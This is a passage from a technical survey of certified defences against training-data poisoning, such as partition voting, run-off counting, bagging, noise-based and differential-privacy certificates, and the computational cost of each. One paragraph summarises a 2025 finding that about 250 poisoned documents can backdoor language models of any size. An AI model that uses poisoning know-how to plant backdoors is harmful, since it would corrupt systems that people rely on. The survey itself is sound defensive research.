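Wang and Feizi define the data-to-complexity ratio as N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of examples that one network needs to reach the target accuracy. Using this ratio as the largest k assumes that the ensemble is no more accurate than its members. On ImageNet, voting added only 3 to 8 points to top-1 accuracy and 2 to 11 points to top-100 accuracy, and the accurate ensembles had accurate members. In principle, though, many weak classifiers that make different mistakes could still vote accurately.

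The top-100 results show how cautious the estimate is. For a target of 90% accuracy, the estimate is three groups, because one network reaches 90.92% on a third of the data but only 85.71% on a quarter. The ensemble still reaches 91.95% with four groups. For a target of 80%, the estimate is seven or eight groups, because one network meets the target on a seventh of the data but not on a ninth. The ensemble still exceeds 80% with 16 groups. On CIFAR-10, voting added 14 to 21 points, so the estimate would be even more cautious.

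Training one network at each of the five group sizes takes about 2.9 hours in total, compared with 15.8 hours for the five full ensembles. The estimate covers only accuracy, so a defender who needs a particular certificate also has to check the vote gap.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The ratio N/n comes from the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the proposed limit on all defences. Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for one test input at a time, because some inputs are harder to learn than others. A handwritten 1, for instance, usually takes fewer training examples to recognise than an 8.

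For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on N examples, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed can reduce its accuracy on that input to random guessing by inserting or deleting, on average, at most on the order of N/n examples.

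The simplest case they proved is a task that requires pure memorisation. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. In a training set of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times. An attacker who deletes those 50 copies leaves no information about its label, so no defence can do better than guessing. The number of deletions is N/1,000, as the conjecture predicts.

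If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence for a given learner. With N/n groups and a winning class that leads by a share p − q of the votes, the certificate is about (p − q)/2 × N/n, a fixed fraction of the limit. Other voting methods can improve that fraction, but any larger gain requires a learner that needs fewer examples.

The limit applies to attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this limit overstates the danger from attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because poison that changes one prediction may not help change another.

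Later theory on targeted attacks is consistent with the conjecture but suggests that smaller attacks can also do a lot of harm. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) covers families of two-class classifiers. A family's flexibility, d, is the largest number of examples to which it can fit every possible labelling. More flexible families generally need more examples to learn. A 2022 result is that if an attacker poisons a share η of the data and some classifier in the family is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is on the order of d × η. The 2025 result is that without such a perfect classifier, the extra error compared with the family's best classifier is about √(d × η).

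Both errors become large as η approaches 1/d, which corresponds to about N/d poisoned examples and resembles the conjectured limit. Below that point, they differ a great deal. If d × η is 0.01, the first formula gives an error of about 1% and the second about 10%, ignoring constant factors.

### What a more data-efficient learner costs

Wang and colleagues tested the practical side of the conjecture by changing only how they trained the base classifiers. They used AutoAugment, which applies ready-made rules for rotating, recolouring and otherwise varying the training images. The new classifiers matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on German traffic signs. The researchers then increased the number of groups until base accuracy fell back to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could withstand attacks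 roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on traffic signs.

AutoAugment's rules were learned from data, so a defender has to make sure the attacker could not have influenced them. Wang and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-10 with rules learned from ImageNet, which avoids using the poisoned dataset to choose the rules.

The stronger guarantees took more computation. The original classifiers trained for 200 epochs, while the new ones trained for 600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on traffic signs. Total passes over the data do not depend on k, so training took about three and five times the computation. Wang and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16, resulting in roughly 24 and 40 times as many updates, so training time probably increased by more than computation did. They did not report training times. The computation needed for prediction rose with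 the number of groups, about twofold on CIFAR-10 and three- to fourfold on traffic signs.

A defender could instead use a better learner to reduce the number of classifiers. The formula k = 2r / (p − q) gives 50 classifiers for a certificate of 9 when the winning class leads by 36% of the votes, as on CIFAR-10. If a better learner raised the lead to 60%, 30 classifiers would be enough, and prediction would take 40% less computation.

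Wang and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour method, which has no networks to train. Each base classifier returns the most common label among the training images in its group that are close to the test image, and abstains if none is close enough. The ensemble's guarantees were similar to those of an earlier nearest-neighbour defence, which had withstood much larger attacks than Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. Each prediction compares the test image with every training image once, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of groups.

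### Larger ensembles of pretrained models

By 2026, pretrained models had made much smaller groups practical. Ghitu and Wicker tested a task with 150 software tools using groups of 100 examples, so each group had no examples of some tools. The models could learn from so little because they had already been trained on large amounts of text. Ghitu and Wicker also kept training short by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

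The models kept their full width, so prediction remained slow. Adjusting only the last three of the 16 layers made prediction about six times as fast, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median certificate from 249 to 163. Mohgaonkar and colleagues likewise argued in 2026 that the number of base classifiers still limits how far such defences can scale.

The certificate of 249 covers only the 50,000 examples used for fine-tuning. All 500 models start from the same pretrained weights, so an attacker who poisoned the pretraining data could affect every vote at once. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested such attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the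 smallest. By contrast, the number of poisoned examples that a voting defence can certify against grows in proportion to the dataset if the groups stay the same size. To extend that guarantee to pretraining, a defender would have to pretrain a separate model on each group, and each group would need enough text to produce a useful model.

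## Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election: more classifiers or a better count

A defender using Deep Partition Aggregation can seek larger certificates by adding groups, which leaves less data for each classifier, or by finding a better learner. Two later methods keep the learner and the amount of data per classifier the same. Finite Aggregation trains many more classifiers on overlapping groups, while Run-Off Election adds a second round of voting among the existing classifiers.

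### Finite Aggregation

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the training data into kd small parts by hashing. They send each part to d of the kd classifiers, and each classifier trains on d parts. This is 1/k of the data, the same share as with k disjoint groups. If d is 1, the method is Deep Partition Aggregation.

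With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine parts and nine classifiers, each numbered from 0 to 8. The defender fixes three random offsets and adds each one to a part's number to get the three classifiers that train on it, starting again from 0 after 8. If the offsets are 0, 1 and 3, part 0 goes to classifiers 0, 1 and 3, and part 7 goes to classifiers 7, 8 and 1. Classifier 3 trains on parts 0, 2 and 3, which together hold a third of the data.

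If every classifier has the ordinary model's architecture and trains for the usual number of epochs, the two ratios are

training ratio = kd × (1/k) = d

prediction ratio = kd.

In this example they are 3 and 9, compared with 1 and 3 for three disjoint groups. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, Wang and colleagues tested values of d up to 32, which requires 1,600 classifiers. At the speed Levine and Feizi measured in 2020, training them would take about 40 hours instead of 75 minutes. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, there are 38,400 classifiers, which would take nearly nine days to train instead of 6.6 hours. Deleting one example also takes more computation, because the defender has to retrain d classifiers instead of one.

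### Why overlap can help

One poisoned example now reaches d classifiers, but there are also d times as many votes, so a simple count gives about the same certificate as before. The improvement comes from checking how the d classifiers that share a part vote. An attacker who reaches a classifier can narrow the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two votes if that classifier votes for the winner, by one if it votes for a third class, and not at all if it already votes for the runner-up.

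Suppose six classifiers with disjoint groups cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which ties cat and dog at two votes each. With 12 classifiers and the same vote shares, six vote for cat and two for each of the others. Suppose each part of the training data goes to two neighbouring classifiers, and no two neighbours vote the same way. A poisoned example can turn both of its classifiers to dog, but at most one of them was voting for cat, so at worst cat still leads by five votes to four.

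In general, let a_j be the number of classifiers using part j that vote for the winner A, and b_j the number that vote for a rival B. One poisoned example in part j can narrow the gap by at most

Δ_j = d + a_j − b_j.

The prediction survives r changes if, for every rival, the r largest values of Δ_j add up to no more than n_A − n_B − t, where t is again 1 if a tie would go to the rival. Checking this takes a few additions per part and a sort, which is negligible next to running kd networks.

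The formula also limits how much overlap can achieve. If p and q are the vote shares of the winner and the rival, the average of Δ_j over all parts is d(1 + p − q). The r largest values add up to at least r times that average, so the certificate cannot exceed

k(p − q) / (1 + p − q),

whereas disjoint groups with the same vote shares give k(p − q)/2. For the median CIFAR-10 image with 50 groups, p − q was 0.36, so overlap could raise the certificate from 9 to at most 13. A very close vote could nearly double its certificate, but a unanimous one gains nothing. The largest possible certificate is still about k/2, however large d is.

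This gain is small when d is small because the attacker can choose the most damaging parts. If d = 5 and each classifier independently has a 60% chance of voting for the winner, all five classifiers that use a given part vote for the winner about 8% of the time. With k = 50 there are 250 parts, so the attacker can do full damage with about 19 of them. With d = 32, there would almost certainly be no such parts.

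### Certified accuracy as d increases

Wang and colleagues used the same network and training settings as Levine and Feizi. Their 2022 results for a selection of attack sizes were:

| Dataset | k | Changes | d = 1 | d = 8 | d = 16 | d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.45% | 92.75% | 92.97% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 77.31% | 78.91% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.07% | 59.80% | 60.55% | 61.31% |
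| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 47.40% | 48.85% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.36% | 19.72% | 19.90% | 19.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 36.05% | 37.56% | not tested |
| GTSRB | 50 | 10 | 74.15% | 74.24% | 74.66% | 76.26% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 15 | 64.14% | 63.33% | 63.77% | 66.32% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 32.36% | 33.95% | 34.96% |

Accuracy without an attack hardly changed with d, so the only drawback of a larger d is the extra computation, but the gains are small in proportion to it. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, training 32 times as many classifiers raises median certified robustness from 9 to about 10. Wang and colleagues also compared the new certificates with the simple count on the same sets of classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble with k = 50, the new count gave a larger certificate for 1.5% of test images when d was 5 and for 38% when d was 32. For those images, the certificate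 grew by an average of one change or slightly more.

Against larger attacks, adding disjoint groups takes far less computation. With 250 disjoint groups, 34% of CIFAR-10 images have a certificate of at least 20, at a training ratio of about 1. With k = 50 and d = 32, the share is 20% and the training ratio is 32. However, accuracy without an attack is lower with 250 groups, at 56% compared with 70%.

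### Run-Off Election

Rezaei and colleagues proposed Run-Off Election in 2023. In the first round, the classifiers vote as usual, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, each classifier votes for whichever of the two it had already scored higher, so classifiers whose top class was eliminated still contribute to the result.

Ooi, in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a thesis at Imperial College London, illustrates this with six classifiers:

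| Classifier | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog |
| 6 | horse | cat |
| Total | cat 3, dog 2, horse 1 | cat 4, dog 2 |

Under the ordinary vote, cat leads by one and the certificate is 0, because a single classifier switching from cat to dog would put dog ahead. The run-off has a certificate of 1 if ties go to cat. One poisoned example can at most bring the second round to three votes each, which cat wins. It also cannot knock cat out in the first round, because two other classes would have to overtake cat. The better certificate requires no extra training or runs of the networks, so both ratios are unchanged.

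The certificate has to cover both ways in which the winner can lose. For the first round, the defender takes each pair of rivals and finds the fewest changes that would put both ahead of the winner. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival closes that gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. The fewest changes for gaps of i and j are therefore

m(i, j) = 1 + min{m(i − 1, j − 2), m(i − 2, j − 1)},

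and once either gap is down to 1 or less, the remaining number is half the larger gap, rounded up. For the second round, the defender considers each rival in turn. That rival has to reach the run-off and then beat the winner in it, so the number of changes needed is at least the larger of the two requirements. The certificate is one less than the smallest number found over both rounds.

The defender can calculate all values of m once and reuse them for every input. For 50 votes, Ooi fills in a table of 52 × 52 entries, and for 1,200 votes the table has about 1.4 million entries. With ten classes, each input then needs 36 lookups for the first round and nine head-to-head counts for the second. The defender has to keep every classifier's scores as well as its vote, but certification still takes negligible computation.

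A second round can also weaken a certificate. Suppose five of ten classifiers vote for cat, two for dog and one each for three other classes. Cat leads by three, so the ordinary certificate is 1. If the last three classifiers all prefer dog to cat, the run-off is tied at five each and its certificate is 0. The gains outweighed the losses on all three datasets in Ooi's tests.

### The same computation spent on extra seeds

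Finite Aggregation trains d times as many classifiers as Deep Partition Aggregation, so a fair comparison gives the simpler method the same amount of computation. Rezaei and colleagues did this with a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains d classifiers on each disjoint group using different random seeds, averages their scores and casts one vote per group. The training ratio is d and the prediction ratio is kd, as for Finite Aggregation, but a poisoned example still affects only one vote. Averaging removes some of the random error from each group's vote, which tends to widen the vote gap.

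Ooi reran the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. The last four columns show certified accuracy against 3, 5, 10 and 20 changes.

| Defence | Classifiers | Training ratio | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 1 | 63.41% | 58.71% | 46.30% | 19.46% |
| The same with run-off | 50 | 1 | 64.06% | 59.82% | 48.99% | 21.36% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 16 | 800 | 16 | 64.56% | 60.00% | 48.16% | – |
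| The same with run-off | 800 | 16 | 65.37% | 61.37% | 50.74% | – |
| Boosted with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 16 | 65.08% | 61.67% | 52.79% | 27.43% |
| Boosted with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 32 | 65.27% | 61.72% | 52.95% | 27.56% |

The two missing values are for tests on only 100 images, too few to compare with the rest.

Fifty classifiers with a run-off do about as well as 800 with Finite Aggregation, falling half a point behind against three changes and coming out 0.8 points ahead against ten. On MNIST, Ooi's 1,200 classifiers with a run-off certified 79.5% of images against 300 changes. Wang and colleagues certified 78.9% with 19,200 classifiers and 80.2% with 38,400.

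Overlapping groups lose their advantage when computation is equal. With a run-off in both cases and d = 16, Finite Aggregation is 0.3 points ahead of the boosted ensemble against three changes, 0.3 behind against five and two behind against ten. Against ten changes, the extra training adds 1.8 points over 50 classifiers with a run-off if it is used for overlap, and 3.8 if it is used for extra seeds. Going from 16 seeds to 32 doubles the computation but adds less than 0.2 points at every attack size.

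Boosting helps most against large attacks. On MNIST, certified accuracy against 500 changes was 32.4% for the ordinary vote, 37.0% with a run-off and 43.9% with a run-off and 16 seeds per group. In Ooi's results for traffic signs, the boosted row repeats the unboosted certified accuracies exactly, which looks like a copying error, so those results don't help to judge boosting. The run-off alone added 0.4 to 2.2 points on traffic signs.

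Rezaei and colleagues reported that boosting with a run-off improved on earlier defences by around 12 to 27 percentage points. In Ooi's reruns on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest improvement, even over the ordinary vote, was 11.4 points. A defender deciding whether to train 16 times as many classifiers should plan on Ooi's lower figures.

### Newer ways of counting

No voting rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to outperform Run-Off Election at certifying a single classification. Recently, researchers have mostly kept the existing rules and changed what the defender counts, or, like Mohgaonkar and colleagues, examined the internals of the classifiers.

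Ooi's own contribution is to certify a batch of test inputs together. Certified accuracy allows a different attack on each input, but a real attacker must choose one attack before training. Suppose three classifiers label three images, each image gets two correct votes and one wrong one, and each classifier is wrong once. An attacker who can choose one classifier to control can change the prediction for any given image, so no image has a certificate above 0. But the image that the chosen classifier already mislabelled keeps its two correct votes, so at least a third of the predictions stay correct.

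For larger batches, Ooi uses an integer-programming solver to find the most errors that one attack can cause. On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint groups and ten changes, the solver raises the guaranteed accuracy from 46.3% to 54.3% without any further training. It raises the accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2% with a run-off, and from 52.8% to 58.4% with a run-off and 16 seeds.

The extra computation moves into certification. For the ordinary vote, the solver took an average of 547 seconds per batch of 400 images, or about 3.8 hours for 10,000 images. That is three times as long as Levine and Feizi took to train all 50 classifiers. The boosted ensemble needed only about half an hour for 10,000 images, because it casts one vote per group however many seeds it uses. Finite Aggregation with d = 16 has 800 separate votes, so Ooi had to cut the batches to 40 images. Each batch took 356 seconds, and 10,000 images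 would take about 25 hours. The smaller batches also limited the improvement in the guarantee, which rose only from 48.2% to 52.9%.

A joint guarantee limits the total number of errors without showing which predictions are safe. It suits someone who needs to know a model's worst-case accuracy on a test set. A service that answers one request at a time still needs a certificate for each prediction.

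Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation keeps the ordinary vote but counts only the changes needed to make one particular harmful output win. To change the fewest votes, the attacker takes them from the leading output until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, giving every vote to the harmful output. If 100 language models cast 45 votes for each of two harmless outputs and ten for a harmful one, the ordinary certificate is 0, because one changed vote can decide between the first two. For the harmful output to win outright, the attacker would have to change 24 votes, 12 from each of the others. The count takes almost no computation, but the defender has to specify the harmful output in advance.

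## Bagging and noisy copies: ensembles drawn at random

The voting defences described so far use a fixed rule to decide which classifiers are trained on each example, so the defender can count exactly how many votes an attacker can affect. Other defences use randomly chosen training data for each classifier, or add random noise to the data. Their guarantees apply to the average vote over every possible random choice. Nobody can train that many models, so the defender trains a sample and estimates the average from it. A useful estimate often takes hundreds of models, even when the attack is small.

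### Bagging

Bagging is an old method for making a model's predictions more stable. The defender draws s examples at random from a training set of n, allowing repeats, and trains a classifier on them. The defender does this N times, and the N classifiers vote. Jia, Cao and Gong proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the same procedure protects against poisoning.

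Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n examples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so all s draws miss them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The attacker therefore reaches a share 1 − (1 − r/n)^s of all possible classifiers. At worst, every one of those classifiers switches from the winning class to the runner-up. If p and q are the true vote shares of these two classes, the prediction is safe when

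p − q > 2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)^s).

With 60,000 training examples and 100 draws per classifier, replacing 100 examples affects 15.4% of the possible classifiers. The winning label then needs a lead of 30.7 percentage points to be certified. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm.

The certificate also depends on what the attacker can do. If the vote is 80% to 20%, the same settings certify a prediction against 213 replacements, 282 insertions or 547 deletions. A replacement counts as one change here, rather than two as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

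If every classifier has the ordinary model's architecture and makes the usual number of passes over its data, the ratios are

training ratio = Ns / n

prediction ratio = N.

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 classifiers in each of the settings below, so the prediction ratio was 1,000. The training ratio depended on the number of draws.

| Dataset | Training examples | Draws per classifier | Training ratio |
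|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 60,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, more draws | 60,000 | 100 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, only 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 50 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, default | 50,000 | 500 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 50,000 | 100 | 2 |

With 100 draws on MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi's method, with 1,200 disjoint groups, certified 92.1% against 100 changes and 77% against 300. Replacing an image counts as two changes, so covering 100 replaced images requires a certificate against 200 changes, which their method would provide for between 77% and 92% of test images. Bagging is therefore competitive on accuracy, with a similar training ratio and a slightly lower prediction ratio.

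Drawing more examples per classifier improves accuracy when there is no attack, but certified accuracy then falls faster as the attack grows, because each classifier is more likely to have drawn a poisoned example. Pretrained features ease this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues raised certified accuracy considerably by training small classifiers on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

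### What 100 and 1,000 models can establish

The inequality above uses the true vote shares, which the defender can only estimate from a sample of classifiers. If 60 of 100 classifiers vote for cat, the true share might be 60%, or it might be 50% and the sample might have more cat votes by chance. The defender therefore uses a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share.

The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If x of N classifiers vote for the winner, the bound is the value of p for which

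P(at least x votes out of N, when the true share is p) = α,

where α is the accepted risk of error. The number of votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Jia and colleagues set α to 0.001.

The table applies this to a single input with two classes, 60,000 training examples and 100 draws per classifier. The last column gives the certificate the defender would get if they knew that the true share equalled the observed one.

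| Observed share for winner | Lower bound, N = 100 | Certificate | Lower bound, N = 1,000 | Certificate | Certificate if share were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | none | 55% | 31 | 63 |
| 80% | 65% | 99 | 76% | 179 | 213 |
| 100% | 93% | 339 | 99% | 406 | 414 |

If the winner gets 60% of the vote, 100 models are too few to establish that it has a true majority, so the defender has to abstain. With 1,000 models the defender can establish the majority, but the certificate is only half as large as the true share might justify. The extra 900 models add much less when the vote is unanimous.

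Preparing for a smaller attack hardly reduces the number of models needed. A single poisoned example can affect only 0.17% of the possible classifiers in this setting, so a true lead of a third of a percentage point would withstand it. But the defender still has to show that the lead exists, and detecting a majority with share p takes roughly 2.4 / (p − 0.5)² models, or about 240 for a 60% share, 950 for 55% and 24,000 for 51%.

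Three classifiers trained on disjoint groups of the training data can certify a prediction against one change to that data if they all agree. When the classifiers are trained on random samples instead, agreement among three shows only that more than 10% of all such classifiers would make the same prediction, and ten must agree to show that a majority would.

However, the certificate's cap depends on the ratio n/s rather than on the number of random classifiers. A hundred disjoint groups can never certify more than 50 changes, but 100 unanimous classifiers in the table certify 339. Each saw at most 100 of the 60,000 examples, so an attacker needs hundreds of poisoned examples to reach half of all possible classifiers.

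Certifying many inputs requires a stricter bound. Jia and colleagues train one set of 1,000 classifiers and use it for all 10,000 test images. To keep the risk of even one wrong certificate at 0.1%, they divide α by the number of images. With 600 votes out of 1,000, this lowers the certificate in the example from 31 to 10. Training a new set of 1,000 classifiers for each image instead would take ten million runs.

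### Hash Bagging

A defender could avoid the estimate by treating the N trained classifiers as the whole ensemble and checking which of them trained on each example. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary bagging does badly on this test, because some examples end up in many training sets by chance. With 50 classifiers that each draw 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, an image is in one training set on average. But about 20 images should be in six training sets, and five well-chosen images of this kind can affect more than half of the classifiers. In their experiments, certified accuracy fell to zero at five changes.

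Hash Bagging replaces the random draws with hashing. One hash function divides the data into n/s disjoint groups of about s examples each, and one classifier trains on each group. If the defender wants more than n/s classifiers, a second hash function divides the same data differently. Each example then reaches at most one classifier per hash function. The certificate is exact, and the defender can choose N and s independently. When Ns equals n, a single hash function is enough and the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

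Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was strongest when the classifiers together used every example once. On a bank marketing dataset, they trained each classifier on 5% of the data, so 20 classifiers used every example once and 40 used every example twice. Using 40 classifiers instead of 20 doubled the training and prediction ratios. Against the largest attack they tested, certified accuracy was 38.8% with 20 classifiers and 37.5% with 40. The extra votes did not help because each poisoned example could change two votes instead of one.

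They also aimed to certify a whole test set jointly. As in Ooi's later work, an integer-programming solver looks for the one attack that changes the most predictions. For ordinary bagging, the solver chooses which training examples to poison, which gives 2^50,000 combinations on CIFAR-10. For Hash Bagging, it chooses only which classifiers to corrupt, which gives 2^50 combinations with 50 classifiers.

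The problem is still hard. The solver found the exact answer within 100 seconds on two datasets with two classes each. It could not finish on images with ten classes, so Chen and colleagues limited it to two seconds for each prediction that the attack might change. With 50 classifiers and ten changes on CIFAR-10, about 4,700 of the 10,000 predictions were at risk, so the solver could run for up to about 2.6 hours in total.

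Splitting the test set into smaller batches improved the result because the solver came closer to the exact answer on them within the time limit. If every problem were solved exactly, larger batches would always give guarantees at least as strong, because the attacker would have to use one attack on more images. Certified accuracy against ten changes was 47.1% with separate certificates, 48.5% with one joint problem, and 51.1% with batches. Ooi's later improvement on a similar ensemble was about twice as large.

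### Noisy copies of the whole dataset

Bagging withstands an attack because most classifiers are trained without the poison. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) train every classifier on the whole training set, including the poison, but add different random noise to the images for each one. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's trigger, models trained with and without the trigger are hard to tell apart, so their average votes must be similar.

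The certificate therefore limits the size of the changes. If δ_i is the pattern the attacker adds to training image i, the prediction is safe as long as

√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + …) < R,

where ‖δ_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and R depends on the amount of noise and the vote shares. Adding a pattern of size 0.1 to 100 images gives a total of 1. An attacker who can insert entirely new images easily exceeds any useful R, so the method suits faint triggers and cannot replace a certificate against arbitrary poisoning.

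Each classifier trains on all n examples, so the training ratio is N. The prediction ratio is also N. Weber and colleagues used 1,000 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To reduce the computation, they started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the data for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette. On MNIST that is 60 images per classifier, so 1,000 classifiers process about as many images in one pass as a single model trained on the full dataset. Training each classifier on all 60,000 images would take 1,000 times as much computation.

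The noise lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from about 60% to 57% on CIFAR-10 and by one to three points on ImageNette. With triggers of size 0.1, Weber and colleagues certified 23% to 24% of the MNIST test images on which a backdoor had fooled an ordinary model, 24% of such images on CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette.

These results also depended on adding noise to the test image. A network trained only on noisy images does poorly on clean ones, so each classifier adds its own fixed noise pattern to every input. A hash of the trained model determines the pattern, which keeps the prediction reproducible. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy from about 20% to 80% for very small changes, without any further training.

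For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues found a way to compute the average vote exactly, so the defender doesn't have to train a sample of models. Certifying one input took 2.5 seconds, which was two to three times as fast as the sampled neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times as fast on CIFAR-10. The method worked well on a spam dataset, with certified accuracy of 33% to 42% on the attacked messages, but it certified fewer than 2% of attacked images. An exact formula also exists for linear models under label flipping.

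*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a related scheme that randomly changes pixel values and labels. Jia and colleagues compared it with bagging on the 1s and 7s of MNIST, training 1,000 classifiers for each method. The noisy scheme trained every classifier on all 13,007 images, while bagging trained each on 50 random draws from them. Bagging ran faster and certified 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned examples, while the noisy scheme certified none. The noisy scheme's certificate counts each changed pixel value or label separately, so replacing one whole image counts as 785 changes.

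### Triggers in the test input

A bagging certificate covers changes to the training data, but not the trigger that a backdoor attacker adds to the test input. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise to cover both with one certificate.

BagFlip trains each classifier on a random subsample of the training data, with some pixel values and labels replaced at random. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The noise gives some protection against the trigger, and the subsampling keeps most of the poisoned examples out of most classifiers' training sets. The certificate holds only if the attacker stays within a limit on the number of poisoned training examples and a limit on the number of values changed in each example and in the test input.

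Because each classifier still trains on s examples, the training ratio is Ns/n, as in bagging. Certification takes more work because the defender has to compute how likely each combination of subsample and noise is with and without the attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that this computation takes on the order of d³ + s²d² steps for inputs with d values. The paper's own formula gives the same certificates in about s²e² steps, where e is the number of values the attacker can change in each example.

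For MNIST images with 784 pixels, 100 draws and ten changed pixels, that is roughly 6.6 billion steps compared with one million, ignoring constant factors. The defender does this preparation once for each attack size, so training and running the networks may account for most of the total computation with BagFlip's method too.

Because BagFlip uses the same noise for pixels and labels, it can certify predictions against label changes only when a pixel has as many possible values as there are classes. It therefore cannot do so for black-and-white digits, where a pixel has two possible values and a label has ten.

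In 2023, Zhang and colleagues removed the random sampling. Their method, PECAN, trains one network on each of k disjoint groups, as Deep Partition Aggregation does. For each test input, it uses an existing verification method to check whether any trigger of the allowed size could change each network's vote. A vote that passes is safe from the trigger, and the defender assumes the attacker controls all the others.

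Suppose 50 networks cast 40 votes for cat and ten for dog, and the check succeeds for 32 of the cat votes and six of the dog votes. The trigger might turn the other 12 votes to dog, leaving cat ahead by 32 to 18. Half of that gap is 7, so the prediction survives seven changes to the training data together with the trigger, if ties go to cat. Without a trigger, the certificate would be 15. In general, it is

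⌊(a − b − u − t) / 2⌋,

where a and b are the checked votes for the winner and the rival, u is the number of unchecked votes, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival.

PECAN's certificates hold with certainty, so there is no minimum sample size. Its training ratio is about 1 if the networks train for the usual number of epochs, and its prediction ratio is k. The extra computation is k checks for each input. A simple check, which carries upper and lower limits for every value through the network, takes about two forward passes. More precise checks can take far longer, but they leave fewer votes unchecked and so give larger certificates.

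### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each example on every update and then adds noise. If adding or removing one example hardly changes the probability of producing any particular model, a poisoned example can't change the average prediction much.

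*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, turns this into a certificate. It uses the full trade-off between the strength of the privacy limit and the chance that the limit fails, which earlier work summarised more coarsely. This gave higher certified accuracy than earlier certificates based on DP-SGD. The paper also reports an error in one earlier method, which did not account for the attacker's influence growing with the number of poisoned examples.

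The certificate again concerns an average over random training runs, so the defender has to train many models and apply a Clopper–Pearson bound. As with bagging, if 60% of runs vote for one of two classes, the defender needs about 240 runs just to establish that the class has a majority. Unlike in bagging, every run uses the whole dataset, so the training ratio for N runs is at least N.

Saxena and colleagues compared their method with Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 100 groups on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. Both methods started from the same pretrained network. Each DP-SGD model made eight passes over the data with 50 altered versions of every image, so it processed 400 copies of each image. The Deep Partition Aggregation classifiers made at most 400 passes, but each trained only on its own group. An ensemble of 200 therefore processed no more images than a single DP-SGD model,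 and 240 DP-SGD models would take at least 240 times as much computation as that ensemble.

Certification takes longer for larger attacks. To cover a total of R additions and deletions, the defender has to check R + 1 cases, from all deletions to all additions. These checks are numerical and need no further training.

The same framework can extend Deep Partition Aggregation to protect against triggers. The defender adds random noise to the test input, whereas PECAN checks each network. An attacker who makes R changes can affect a randomly chosen group with probability at most R/k, and the framework combines this bound with the effect of the noise. Training still takes k runs, 100 or 130 in the MNIST experiments. The extra computation comes at prediction time, when the defender estimates the vote from many noisy copies of the input.

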